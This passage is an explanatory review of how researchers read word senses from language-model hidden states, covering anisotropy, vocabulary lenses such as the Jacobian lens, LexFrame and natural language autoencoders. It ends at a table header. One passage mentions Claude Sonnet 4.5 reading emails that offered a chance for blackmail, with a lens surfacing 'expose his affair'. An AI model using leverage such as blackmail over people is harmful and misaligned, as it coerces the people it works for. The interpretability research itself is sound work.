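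The best reply for Scott and colleagues is that they only needed to rule out one explanation for the smaller distance, which was that the two states had become interchangeable. For these pairs, the states clearly had not. The prediction also carries more information than a single guessed word, because it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Even if "was" is the most likely next word after both senses of "bank", "eroded" may be far more probable after one of them.

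The architecture doesn't guarantee the middle-layer results either. After a swap there, many later layers can still read the original context from earlier positions, yet most of the top ten tokens already come from the other sentence. By the middle of the model, the state at "bank" has evidently collected much of the context the prediction needs.

This reply supports the claim that late layers still represent the two uses differently. To show that they still represent the word's sense itself, an experiment would have to vary the sense and the predicted next word independently.

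### When most vectors point the same way

The example states (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a high cosine because they share a large first entry. Real hidden states also share large components. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found that the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words in GPT-2 was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. This is the anisotropy that Liu and colleagues tried to reduce by standardising their vectors.

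Raw similarities are hard to interpret because the average similarity between random words differs between layers. If two uses of "bank" have a similarity of 0.95, they are much more alike than random words in a layer where random words average 0, but less alike than random words in a layer where they average 0.99. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the random-word average from each measurement. After this correction, uses of the same word still became less alike in higher layers. But the words that varied most between contexts included "the", "of" and "to", which aren't ambiguous in the way "bank" is. This variation therefore can't be a direct measure of how many senses a word has.

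Two years later, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced most of the anisotropy to a handful of entries in each vector. In GPT-2's last layer, random words had an average similarity of 0.885, and three of the 768 entries accounted for 97% of it. Similarities computed without those three entries explained only 23% of the variation in the original similarities. Yet setting the dominant entries to zero hardly changed GPT-2's predictions. Across the models they tested, such entries mostly responded to a word's position or to full stops.

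Subtracting an average similarity, as Ethayarajh did, doesn't fully solve this problem, because the same few entries still determine which pairs look more similar than others. Timkey and van Schijndel instead standardised every entry, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that all entries vary on the same scale.

They then compared the similarities between words with people's ratings. Before the correction, the late layers had seemed much worse than the middle ones, but afterwards they matched the ratings about as well or better. This is good evidence that late layers can contain information about meaning that raw cosine similarity misses. It doesn't settle whether late layers separate a word's senses, because Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 sentences, so a word like "bank" would get a single vector that mixes river banks with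 savings banks.

A simpler correction is to subtract the mean vector without rescaling the entries, as *From Associations to Activations* (2026) does at every layer. In the two-state example, the mean is (10, 0), so the states become (0, 1) and (0, −1), and their similarity drops from 0.98 to −1. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) also subtracts the mean before calculating any of the measures it reports. But Timkey and van Schijndel found that subtracting the mean was not enough in GPT-2's last layer, because the dominant entries also vary far more than the others.

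How much standardising matters depends on the text. For Llama 2, *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) reports that similarity rankings before and after standardising correlated at 0.96 for natural English sentences, but only 0.65 for neutral ones. So raw cosine can be fairly reliable for one set of sentences and misleading for another, even in the same model.

*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) describes recent work suggesting that anisotropy may come from the attention mechanism itself and may even help models to generalise, so it isn't simply a fault to correct.

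### Does anisotropy explain the late fall?

Scott and colleagues used raw cosine distances, so part of the fall they found in late layers could be due to anisotropy. Random words in GPT-2's last layer have a cosine similarity of 0.885, or a distance of only 0.115, so a small distance between two uses of "bank" would be normal there.

They argue that anisotropy would have the opposite effect, because it is strongest in the middle layers of decoders, where they found the largest distances. They rely on Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023) for this, but *The Shape of Learning* defines anisotropy differently, as the share of variance that lies along a single direction after subtracting the mean vector.

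These two definitions can give very different scores. The states (10, 1, 0), (10, −1, 0), (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1) have an average cosine similarity of 0.99. Once we subtract the mean, half of the variance lies along any direction in which they differ, so the other score is 0.5. If the first entry is 0 instead of 10, the average cosine similarity falls to −0.33, but the other score is still 0.5. Raw cosine distances depend on the large shared component, which Razzhigaev and colleagues removed, so a peak in their score doesn't show that random words are closest in the middle layers. In GPT-2, Ethayarajh found them closest in the last layer.

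The middle-layer peak may also have little to do with words such as "bank". *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) links a similar compression of the middle layers to the start-of-text marker, whose hidden state becomes extremely long in those layers. Such states carry hardly any information about the text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that these states keep nearly the same direction across layers and inputs once they appear.

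Anisotropy probably doesn't explain the whole fall, though. Ma and colleagues subtracted a random-word baseline in their homonym test, and Liu and colleagues standardised the vectors in theirs. Both still found that Llama separates senses less well after an early peak.

### Direction and length

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, studied which properties of a late state affect the prediction. They gave 144 prompts of the form "Four months from March is" to versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The prompts covered every combination of month and interval from one to twelve. To find a model's answer, they compared only its scores for the 12 months.

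They tried to change the answer in two ways. First, to make the model treat "March" as "July", they averaged the hidden states at each word over all prompts and added the difference between the averages to the state at "March". Second, to change the answer directly, they averaged the states at the last token, "is", over all prompts that led to one answer, did the same for another answer, and added the difference at that token.

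Changing the input month or the interval worked in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and changing the answer at "is" worked in roughly the last third. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found a similar boundary when replacing "Italy" with "France", which no longer changed the answer in the top third of the layers.

The two changes were made at different positions, so the boundary doesn't show that the vector at "March" stops representing the month at that depth. As with "Italy", information about the month had probably reached the later positions by then, and the vector may still contain it.

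Haim and McNamee then compared hidden states from different passages of ordinary text, using 1,000 short and 1,000 long passages from Wikipedia. For each pair of states, they measured the angle and straight-line distance between them and the KL divergence between the model's predictions. For different words, the angle was unrelated to the divergence in the early layers, but in the last third of the layers, pairs with larger angles tended to have more different predictions. Straight-line distance, which depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions, had no stable relation to the divergence.

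They confirmed the role of direction with the months prompts, where changing only the direction of the state at "is" still changed the answer in the late layers. Changing only its length had no effect in any layer. They conclude that in late layers direction determines the prediction, and length carries other information about the word and its context.

The claim about direction is well supported, at least on these prompts. The claim about length is weaker, because the paper inferred it from the mismatch between angle and distance and didn't decode any information from the lengths. The paper explains why changing the length failed by saying that length only makes a prediction more or less certain, but its formula leaves out the final normalisation. In the models used, that step removes the length of the last state almost entirely, so changing that length could hardly have affected the answer.

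Earlier in the model, a state's length can still matter indirectly, because adding the same layer output to a longer state changes its direction less. The states (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way and become the same vector after normalisation, so the next layer computes the same output for both. If that output is (0, 5), the sums are (3, 9) and (6, 13), which point about 6 degrees apart.

This work is compatible with Scott and colleagues' finding that angles shrink while predictions diverge, because Haim and McNamee compared pairs within one layer, while Scott and colleagues compared average distances across layers. With the unembedding rows from the two-state example, the states (10, 1) and (10, −1) are 11.4 degrees apart and their predictions differ by 5.97 nats. For (10, 0.5) and (10, −0.5), the angle is 5.7 degrees and the difference is 2.72 nats. Both angles are small, but the larger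 one goes with the larger difference in prediction.

Haim and McNamee compared occurrences of the same token, such as full stops at the ends of different passages, and found that angle and straight-line distance both matched the model's next-word predictions better in later layers. The same may be true of two occurrences of "bank". If so, their similarity in a late layer mostly reflects how similar their likely next words are, and only indirectly whether they have the same sense.

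### Present, readable and used

A hidden state may not contain a word's sense, or may contain it in a form that a linear probe can't read. If a probe can read the sense, that sense may or may not affect the model's output. Cosine distance can't distinguish between these cases.

Information that distinguishes two meanings of a word is certain to be absent from the residual stream at that word only when the text up to the word is the same, as in "the bank of the river" and "the bank to save money". If the earlier text differs, the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues implies that some difference in the residual stream almost certainly remains, however small.

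A sense can be present in the state without being linearly readable. Suppose the word "bank" produces the state (1, 1) or (−1, −1) when it means a river bank, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) when it means a savings bank, depending on the rest of the context. A linear probe can classify at most three of these four states correctly, but the product of the two entries is always 1 for the river sense and −1 for the savings sense. A feed-forward network can learn to compute something equivalent, so the model could use the sense even though the probe fails.

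The dominant entries in GPT-2 show that information can be readable but largely unused. A probe could easily learn from them whether a token is a full stop, but setting them to zero in the last layer hardly changes the predictions. A successful sense probe could also be reading information that is largely unused. To check, a researcher would have to remove or change what the probe reads and see whether the output changes.

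Scott and colleagues showed that late states differ between the two contexts and that the model uses this difference to predict the next token, but they didn't test whether a linear probe can read the sense from those states. Rizwan and colleagues trained a sense probe on Gemma 3, but it doesn't settle that question either, since it may have relied on recognising the word.

Whether the model uses the sense also depends on which output we examine. The patching experiment examined the prediction of the token right after "bank". A word several places later might depend on the sense too, but the sense could have reached that later position from "bank" in a much lower layer. Then swapping the late state at "bank" would completely change the prediction of the next token but barely affect the rest of the sentence.

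## Do vocabulary lenses show what a word means or what the model may say?

Cosine similarity can show that the vectors at two uses of "bank" differ, but not what the difference is about. A vocabulary lens gives more interpretable results by turning a hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens, such as "river" or "money", can look like a definition of the word.

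Suppose a lens outputs "river" at the word "bank" in "They walked along the river bank". Attention may have copied "river" from the previous word. The state may represent the sense of "bank", since a river is part of what the word means here. Or the model may be likely to write "river" later, since texts about river banks often repeat the word. A lens can only output tokens, so its result is the same in all three cases.

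A different sentence can rule out some of these explanations. Suppose a lens shows "river" at the word "bank" in "They moored the boat at the bank". The lens can't be showing a copy of an earlier word, because "river" doesn't appear in the text. If the model also gives "river" a tiny probability as the next token, the lens isn't showing the next word either. But "river" may still be likely a sentence later, because of the sense "bank" has here. Changing the text therefore can't easily separate what the word means from what the model may soon output.

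### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens (2020) is unreliable in layers that don't yet use the same directions as the output. Gu and colleagues found that it also gets worse as training goes on. They measured the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction, averaged over the layers. It grew from 4.82 nats early in training to 29.06 in the finished model for SmolLM3-3B, and from 2.32 to 5.66 for OLMo3-7B. They attribute this to the middle layers' directions moving away from the output's during training.

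Like the lenses of Lombardo and colleagues, the tuned lens (2023) has a correction for each layer, made up of a matrix and a constant vector. The corrections are trained to match the model's final prediction, so they learn to predict the output even at layers where the state mostly contains something else.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a prompt that required it to identify Mars before reaching the answer, "red". With layers numbered from 0 to 100 by depth, the tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards and never ranked "Mars" first. The logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" before layer 58, and gave "Mars" and then "red" in the later layers.

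In roughly the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's matrix changed almost nothing. The tuned lens did better than the logit lens there because of its constant vector, which is the same for every word in every text and so can't contain information about what a particular word means.

### How the Jacobian lens works

The same paper introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. It starts from how a small change to a hidden state affects the model's final states. A Jacobian is a matrix of these effects, where each entry gives the rate at which one number in a final state changes as one number in the hidden state changes.

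The J-lens includes the effect on the final state at the same position and on those at all later positions. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these Jacobians over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, which gives one matrix per layer:

J(l) = average of ∂hⱼ(L) / ∂hᵢ(l) over texts and positions i and j, with j ≥ i

To read a hidden state h from layer l, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual last steps:

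lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(J(l) · h))

If J(l) were the identity, this would be the logit lens. For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers stopped at the second-to-last layer's states because including the last layer sometimes made the results noisier.

Suppose a state has two entries, and the unembedding rows are (0, 1) for "river" and (1, 0) for "money". At some middle layer, the model represents rivers as (1, 0), so the logit lens outputs "money". If changing either entry at this layer mostly changes the other entry of the final states, J(l) swaps the entries, turning (1, 0) into (0, 1), and the J-lens outputs "river".

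The averaging can also hide effects. If a change to the state raised the score of "river" in half of the texts and lowered it equally in the other half, the average effect would be zero. The J-lens would then show nothing, although the model used that part of the state in every text.

The average includes later positions, where the model may still write something. A high score for "river" therefore means that, over many contexts, states like this one make the model more likely to write "river" now or later. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, likewise describe the lens as finding what the model is disposed to say, whether or not it ends up saying it. The definition doesn't refer to the current word's meaning, so experiments have to establish any connection between the score and that meaning.

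### From noise to the next token

In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers. From about layer 38 to layer 92, it gives recognisable concepts, many of which are neither in the input nor the next token. In the last few layers, its output shifts to the next token.

Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the early layers really lack such concepts or whether the lens fails there. A failure would matter for word meaning because the Llama models in the homonym and Word-in-Context tests separated senses best between about a fifth and a third of the way through their layers. If Sonnet 4.5 is similar, the J-lens is hardest to read at that depth.

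One experiment suggests that something does change near layer 38. The team put a mixture of two country names' embeddings in place of a word's embedding, for example after "My sister has always wanted to visit". In the early layers, the state moved between the two countries roughly in proportion to the mixture. From about layer 38, it stayed near one country, then switched abruptly to the other as the mixture changed. The team measured this without the lens. The switch resembles a model settling on one sense of an ambiguous word, but the experiment mixed two words, not two senses of one word.

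Even in the middle layers, a readout at a word need not be about that word. In another test, the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook" in "crookedly", the J-lens gave "orange" across a range of layers and sometimes "lemon". In the final layers it gave "edly", the rest of the word. "Orange" was unrelated to the meaning of "crookedly", although it was neither a copy of the input nor a forecast of the next token.

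Other readouts do look like meanings. When the model had read only "shark" and a comma, the J-lens gave "whale", "fish", "swimming" and "ocean" at the comma. These words describe sharks and their surroundings, but a text about sharks is also likely to use them. In lists of 80 words from one category, the readouts after the first few items included nearly the whole list, even words the model had not read yet. A list of animals usually continues with more animals, so the readouts could be forecasts, a representation of the category, or both. When a single colour word followed eight animals, colours replaced most of the animals in the readouts.

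### What happens when the word is swapped

Changing a state along a J-lens direction can help separate these explanations. Sonnet 4.5 completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In the middle layers, the J-lens gives "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the state's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest unchanged. The model then answered "6".

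The swap changed the model's answer, a number that depends on which animal the prompt describes. If "spider" had only been a forecast of what the model would say, the swap should have made the model more likely to say "ant". Across 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The "spider" direction might contain some of "8", so they also swapped the answers directly. That swap took effect about 17% of the model's depth later, which suggests that the model works out the animal before the number. But because they swapped the directions at every position in the prompt, the result is evidence about what the whole phrase describes and doesn't show that any one word's vector contains "spider".

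In another experiment, the model was given a passage in Spanish, and the J-lens returned "Spanish" for every task. After the team swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model identified the passage as French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it only had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The results were much the same across eight passages.

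A word in the readout can thus affect the model's answers to questions without affecting how it continues ordinary text. If the J-lens gave "river" at "bank", the model might use that part of the vector to answer a question about the scene but use another part to predict "flooded".

The model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. To break lines at the right width, it has to keep track of how many characters a line contains, yet almost no numbers appeared in the readouts when it was only continuing a text. They appeared when a question required the count. So if the lens doesn't show "river" at "bank", the model may still represent the river sense and use it.

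Most of a hidden state lies outside what the J-lens describes, since a small set of J-lens directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the states. Gurnee and colleagues also split the vectors for particular concepts into two parts: one that matched a few J-lens directions and held 6 to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. When the model had to think of an item and name it, swapping the J-lens part put the new item among the five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. The J-lens therefore seems to find a part of the state that matters especially for what the model can report, but that part may be only a small portion of how the model represents a word.

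### When the edit makes the model say the word

The spider result depends on the model using the new concept and not just outputting the word for it, which other models don't always do. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) applied the J-lens to Mamba models, which carry information forward in a fixed-size memory instead of using attention. They included a transformer, Pythia-2.8B, as a control.

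In one two-step task, an edit changes an unspoken "Brazil" to "Mexico", so the correct answer becomes "Spanish". Such edits often made the model output the substituted concept itself, in this case "Mexico". A lens direction can therefore push the model to say a word, even when that word appears in the readout as an unspoken step.

Their edit may have made this more likely, because it always pushes the state towards the new concept, whereas the original method swaps the amounts of the two concepts. Wang and Reid's swaps redirected answers only to a limited and variable extent, but their Mamba models have at most 2.8 billion parameters and may be worse at two-step questions to begin with. It is still risky to assume that a successful edit has changed how the model interprets a word, unless the test requires an answer other than the word itself.

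### Concepts longer than one token

The J-lens has one direction per token, so it can't name a concept that takes several tokens to write. When Sonnet 4.5 read emails that offered an opportunity for blackmail, the lens returned "black", which someone looking for the colour could easily misread. For photosynthesis, the best it returned was "phot". In both cases the reader has to guess the rest of the word. This may matter little for "bank", because "river" and "money" can label its senses and are usually single tokens, but many senses have no single-token label.

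To get around this, Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that stopped just before the word would appear. The researchers averaged the hidden states at the last token of these passages, subtracted the average for other words and rescaled the result to get the word's template. The lens could read "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words. Swapping the Tchaikovsky template with the Beethoven template changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German.

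This solves the problem of length but ties the lens even more closely to the model's output, because a template for "river" is the average state of a model about to output "river". The template lens also shared a fault of the tuned lens. In early layers, it sometimes gave the final answer where the J-lens gave an intermediate step.

### The GPT-2 test and the outside reviews

An independent test on GPT-2 compared how highly the J-lens and the logit lens ranked the token that the model itself predicted next. The logit lens did better in all 11 layers tested of GPT-2 Small and in 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 Medium. The J-lens was fitted on only 30 texts, but fitting it on 150 made little difference.

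The original paper reports the same thing for Sonnet 4.5. The J-lens matched the model's next-token predictions less well than the logit lens through most of the layers, and the tuned lens matched them best. Gurnee and colleagues call the J-lens's weaker match "a feature rather than a defect", because they want the lens to show intermediate steps. On six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept, the J-lens found that concept more reliably than either other lens.

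In GPT-2, the J-lens also did worse at predicting tokens one to five places ahead, by roughly 8 to 9 nats in GPT-2 Small, even though its definition includes effects on later positions. This may be because it averages over all later positions and no training adjusts its probabilities, which could make it bad at predicting an exact token at an exact place. The test didn't look for unspoken intermediate concepts, so it doesn't show whether the J-lens can find them in such small models.

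Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, had more success. Anthropic invited him to contribute to the same set of commentaries, and he reproduced some of the findings on an open-weight model, Qwen 3.6 27B, with a lens fitted on 25 texts. He considers the J-lens a useful approximation that will miss some concepts and show others that aren't there. He thinks it is better for suggesting what a model may be representing than for confirming it.

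Nanda also argues that most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens comes from the later positions. Versions restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens, although they seemed more useful in earlier layers. If he is right, the J-lens finds unspoken concepts largely because it is sensitive to what the model might output later.

His explanation is that models look up facts before they need them. At "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan", a model may retrieve "basketball" and "Chicago", even though neither is likely to be the next word. Later positions can then use whichever fact is relevant. A lens that gives "basketball" at "Jordan" would show something the model associates with the name and may also say later. Both descriptions would be correct, so examining that one state further could not decide between them.

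### Directions that change with the context

Each lens so far uses the same directions at a given layer for every text. Gu and colleagues proved that this limits how closely any such lens can match how a model uses its own states.

Later layers combine a hidden state with information from earlier tokens, and their output doesn't change linearly with that state. A small change to the state at "bank" might make "flooded" more likely after "the river bank" but have almost no effect after "the savings bank". Gu and colleagues define a token's "lexical readout" at a given state as the direction of change to the state that raises the token's score fastest relative to the average token. The lexical readouts of all tokens together form the state's lexical reference frame.

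A lens has to replace a token's many readouts with a single direction. Write b₁, b₂, …, bₘ for the readouts of one token in m contexts, each scaled to length 1, and b̄ for their mean. If r is the lens's direction, also of length 1, its average cosine similarity with the readouts is

(r · b₁ + … + r · bₘ) / m = r · b̄ ≤ ‖b̄‖

The average is highest when r points the same way as b̄. With many contexts, the squared length of b̄ approaches κ, the average cosine similarity between the token's readouts in two different texts, so no fixed direction can average more than √κ. If κ were 0.25, the limit would be 0.5.

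Halfway through the layers, the limit was 0.30 in SmolLM3-3B and 0.35 in OLMo3-7B. These limits correspond to κ values of about 0.09 and 0.12, so the readouts of the same token in two texts were almost at right angles. More training data for the lens wouldn't raise this limit, because it comes from the model. The J-lens stayed well below the limit at this depth.

The readouts describe effects on the next token in one context, whereas the J-lens deliberately averages over contexts and later positions. A low cosine is therefore compatible with the claim that the J-lens finds what a state generally disposes a model to say, but it means the lens can miss what the state contributes in a given sentence.

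The experiments also matter for edits like the spider swap, which use the same vectors to read a state and to change it. When Gu and colleagues moved states along a token's readout, that token's score rose more than any other's in only 56% of cases in SmolLM3 and 79% in OLMo3. Moving them along a separately calculated direction did this in 98% and almost 100% of cases, respectively. The best direction for measuring a token is therefore often a poor one for adding it, and an edit along it may also change other words.

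### A perfect reading of the output

Gu and colleagues call their alternative to lenses LexFrame. It runs a state through the remaining layers with restricted attention, and the number in brackets sets how much attention it allows. LexFrame[0] replaces attention with a typical output estimated from the state itself. LexFrame[1] lets the state read earlier tokens through attention, but those tokens can't exchange any more information among themselves. LexFrame[∞] doesn't limit attention. The table gives averages over the layers.

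| Method | Divergence from the model's output, SmolLM3 | Divergence, OLMo3 | Same top token, SmolLM3 | Same top token, OLMo3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 29.06 nats | 5.66 nats | 4% | 15% |
| J-lens | 7.51 | 6.19 | 14% | 13% |
| LexFrame[0] | 0.87 | 0.93 | 64% | 64% |
| LexFrame[1] | 0.16 | 0.15 | 86% | 86% |
| LexFrame[∞] | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Halfway through the layers, the directions from LexFrame[1] had an average cosine of 0.97 with the model's own, far above the limit for a lens. But a method can reproduce the model's output perfectly without revealing anything about a word's meaning. LexFrame[∞] runs the rest of the model, so it gives the same next-token probabilities at every layer. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that a reading is informative only if it leaves out some of the remaining computation.

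If a model predicted the same next words after "river bank" and "savings bank", LexFrame[∞] would give the same readings for both senses of "bank" at every layer, even at a layer whose states clearly separate them. A less faithful method might show the difference between the senses at that layer.

In one example, OLMo3 continues "A review of Boulter's performance in The" with "Guardian". At the final "The", LexFrame[1] gives "Times" after layer 12 and "Guardian" from layer 16 on, while the J-lens gives "Guardian" from layer 20 and the logit lens from layer 24. LexFrame predicts the model's next word earliest, but that word is a newspaper's name and not the meaning of "the".

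### Reading several tokens ahead

An older method deals only with later tokens. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked how much of a model's continuation they could recover from a single hidden state. They took the state at the last word of a text such as "Madison Square Garden is located in", put it into an unrelated prompt, and checked whether the model, GPT-J-6B, would then write "New York City".

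The method worked best when the unrelated prompt was trained to bring out this information. At the best layer, it recovered the later tokens with more than 48% accuracy. For the token after the next one, a baseline that used only word-pair frequencies reached 20%. Accuracy on these later tokens peaked in the middle of the 28 layers, whereas accuracy on the next token peaked at the last layer.

The task was easier than the figures suggest. Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. They also gave the model the tokens in between, so it had already received "New" when it had to produce "York". The trained prompt and the remaining layers may also have supplied some of the answer.

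Still, the state evidently contributes some information about later words, and not only when the continuation is a name. Much of this information may also help predict the next token, as in the breadcrumbs explanation. For the text "Marty McFly from", the Future Lens gave "Back to the Future" at "from" after layer 25. The film is relevant to the text, but it isn't what "from" means. The method is designed to show only what the model may say, not what a word means, so its output isn't ambiguous between the two.

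### Descriptions in sentences

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, from May 2026, describe a hidden state in sentences. One model writes a description of the state, and a second model reconstructs the state from that text alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate. A sentence can express distinctions that a list of tokens can't, for example that "bank" refers to the side of a river and that "of" is likely to come next.

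But the two models are trained together, so they can converge on wording that helps the reconstruction even if it isn't true. Gurnee and colleagues warn that this increases the risk of confabulation, meaning plausible statements with no basis in the state. The describing model has also learned a lot about language, so if the state contained only traces of "river" and "bank", the model could infer the right sense of "bank" and describe it as if it had been in the state.

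Accurate reconstruction also doesn't show whether a description reflects the word's meaning or what the model may say. The second model has to recover the whole vector, including the forecast of the next token and any information that may be used at later positions. A good description might therefore mention rivers for any of the reasons that a lens might give "river". We can't tell which reason applies unless the description includes it and we have grounds to believe it.

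Gurnee and colleagues tried to reduce the risk of confabulation with an "oracle lens", which describes a state in short phrases. They first trained the model that reconstructs the state from these phrases, then kept it fixed so that it couldn't adapt to invented descriptions. This made the reconstruction much less complete, covering 31% of the variance in Haiku 4.5's rescaled states.

The oracle lens's phrases can be more specific than single tokens. In the blackmail emails, it gave "expose his affair and" at an unremarkable word near the end of a message. At punctuation and other boundaries, the phrases were often comments on the situation, but at most other tokens they looked like continuations of the text. For example, after "for k" in a piece of code, the lens gave the rest of the line.

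## How should a word's meaning be extracted and checked?

Even if a lens outputs "river" at the word "bank", the state there may not represent the word's sense. A researcher can test this by comparing the states at "bank" in sentences chosen to rule out other explanations. The researcher first has to choose which vectors to compare, and a poor choice can determine the result in advance.

### Words in several pieces

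In a decoder, only the state at the last piece of a split word can contain information from the whole word, so that is normally the state to read. Llama 3.1, for example, splits "corkscrew" into "c", "orks" and "crew", and the states at "c" and "orks" don't depend on "crew". Feng and colleagues averaged the states of all the pieces of a split word, which mixes the one state that can represent the whole word with others that can't. Averaging does less harm in an encoder, where the state at each piece can depend on all the others.

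The last piece also needs a few layers to take in the earlier ones. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) measured how quickly this happens in a 32-layer version of Llama 2. They artificially split words that the model normally reads as one token, and measured success by the cosine similarity between the split and whole forms' states after the second-to-last layer. The word "poor", split into "po" and "or", scored 0.91, while "error", split into "err" and "or", scored only 0.48.

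They then copied the output of one component at "or" from the successful word into the failed one, and checked how far the final state moved towards "poor". Copying from the first layer had no effect. Copying the second layer's attention output closed 53% of the gap, more than any other component. For pairs that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, but copying the second layer's feed-forward output closed 53%. So attention brings in a signal from the earlier piece, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last one.

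For words split into two pieces, the state at the last piece held most of the necessary information by the third layer. For words split into six pieces, it did so by the seventh. Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all twelve models they tested. Models with rotary position encoding took one to five layers, and models with a trained vector for each position, such as GPT-2, took five to ten.

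These results may not fully apply to words like "corkscrew", because the method works only for words that also exist as a single token. *From Tokens to Words* (2024), an earlier study of Llama 2, used words that the tokenizer itself splits in two, and found that the feed-forward networks began to supply the whole word only around layers 3 to 4. The similarity score also partly reflects what the model predicts next. When the score was in the top fifth, the split and whole forms led to the same most likely next token 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the bottom fifth.

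Llama models separate word senses best between about a fifth and a third of the way through their layers, soon after they finish combining the tokens of long words. Comparisons of early layers are therefore safest when the words have the same number of tokens.

### Clues that come too late

The state at "bank" can reflect only the text up to that point. *ICA Lens* (2026), which splits hidden states into interpretable components, gives an example that mentions a bank with vaults and then a bank of earth beside a river. At the second "bank", several components related to finance were active. This fits what the model had read by then, which described only the bank with vaults, even if it looks wrong to someone who has read the whole sentence.

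The simplest solution is to put the clue before the word, as in "the river bank". If the text can't change, a researcher can repeat it and read the word's vector in the second copy, which raised Llama 2's accuracy on the Word-in-Context test by 4.5 points. But at the second "bank", the model can predict the next word by copying it from the first copy, so the vector there may contain an unusually confident prediction. Reading a later position, as in the prompt test with Llama 2, doesn't show what the vector at "bank" contains.

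### Choosing a layer

The best layer varies between models and tests, so a researcher should choose it using one set of words and test it on another. Suppose a researcher tested all 32 layers of a model on 280 sentence pairs, and none of the layers separated senses. The accuracies would scatter around 50% with a standard error of 3 points, and the best of 32 independent results would be about 56% on average. The inflation would be smaller in practice because neighbouring layers give similar results. Even so, picking the best layer on the test data makes a model look better than it is.

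The last layer is usually a poor default. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, trained linear probes on ten models to predict 58 properties of English words, such as how concrete or emotionally positive they are. By their main measure, the last layer was never the best. In the five decoders, fewer than 1% of the best results came from the last fifth of the layers. But these are properties of a word in general, so the result is only weak evidence about which layer best separates two senses of "bank".

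Late layers can represent the meaning of whole sentences well. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) compared English sentences with their paraphrases in DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter decoder. The similarity was low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and it fell clearly only at the last layer.

### Rescaling and averaging

Before using cosine similarity, a researcher should standardise the vectors to reduce the effect of anisotropy. The means and standard deviations should come from the same layer and from a separate, varied set of texts, because subtracting the mean of a sample dominated by one sense can almost erase that sense. Suppose one entry is 1 for the river sense of "bank" and −1 for the financial sense. In a sample of nine river sentences and one financial sentence, the entry's mean is 0.8, so subtracting it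 leaves 0.2 for the river sense and −1.8 for the financial sense.

Anisotropy matters less for a trained probe, because the probe can learn its own scaling. Feng and colleagues found that one form of extra training made their Llama models more anisotropic, but the models still did better on most of the probing tests.

Averaging over positions suits sentences better than words. Acevedo and colleagues found that averaging the vectors of the last three tokens, rather than joining them end to end, made paraphrases look more alike, because averaging ignores word order. Averaging also made sentences with the same grammatical structure look less alike. An average over "the bank by the church" would be as much about the church as about the sense of "bank".

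Averaging over contexts has a similar problem. Tikhomirova and Wulff extracted states for each word in three ways: from the word alone, from a short question about its meaning, and by averaging over 50 ordinary sentences. The average gave the best results for general properties of words. But averaging over 50 sentences with "bank" mixes its senses, so researchers studying senses must sort the occurrences by sense before averaging them.

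### Matching hidden states to brain activity

*Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain, 2026) shows how much these choices can matter. Marquardt and colleagues recorded electrical activity from one person's scalp during about 49 hours of reading Sherlock Holmes stories, one word at a time. They trained decoders to match the activity at each word to that word's vector in Llama-3.1-8B, using the static embedding (layer 0) for some decoders and the hidden state at layer 20 of 32 for others. They avoided the last layer because it presumably reflects expectations about the next token more strongly.

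To score a decoder, they checked how often the right word was among its ten best guesses in a pool of 512 trials, then subtracted the score it got with shuffled predictions. In some pools, all the trials came from one passage of about 600 words. In others, they came from many passages, so a decoder could narrow down the answer by identifying the passage. To measure how much this helped, they replaced the prediction for each word with the prediction for another word in the same passage. The table gives the average scores in percentage points, where 0 is chance.

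| Target vector | Decoder uses earlier brain activity | Within one passage | Across passages | Due to recognising the passage |
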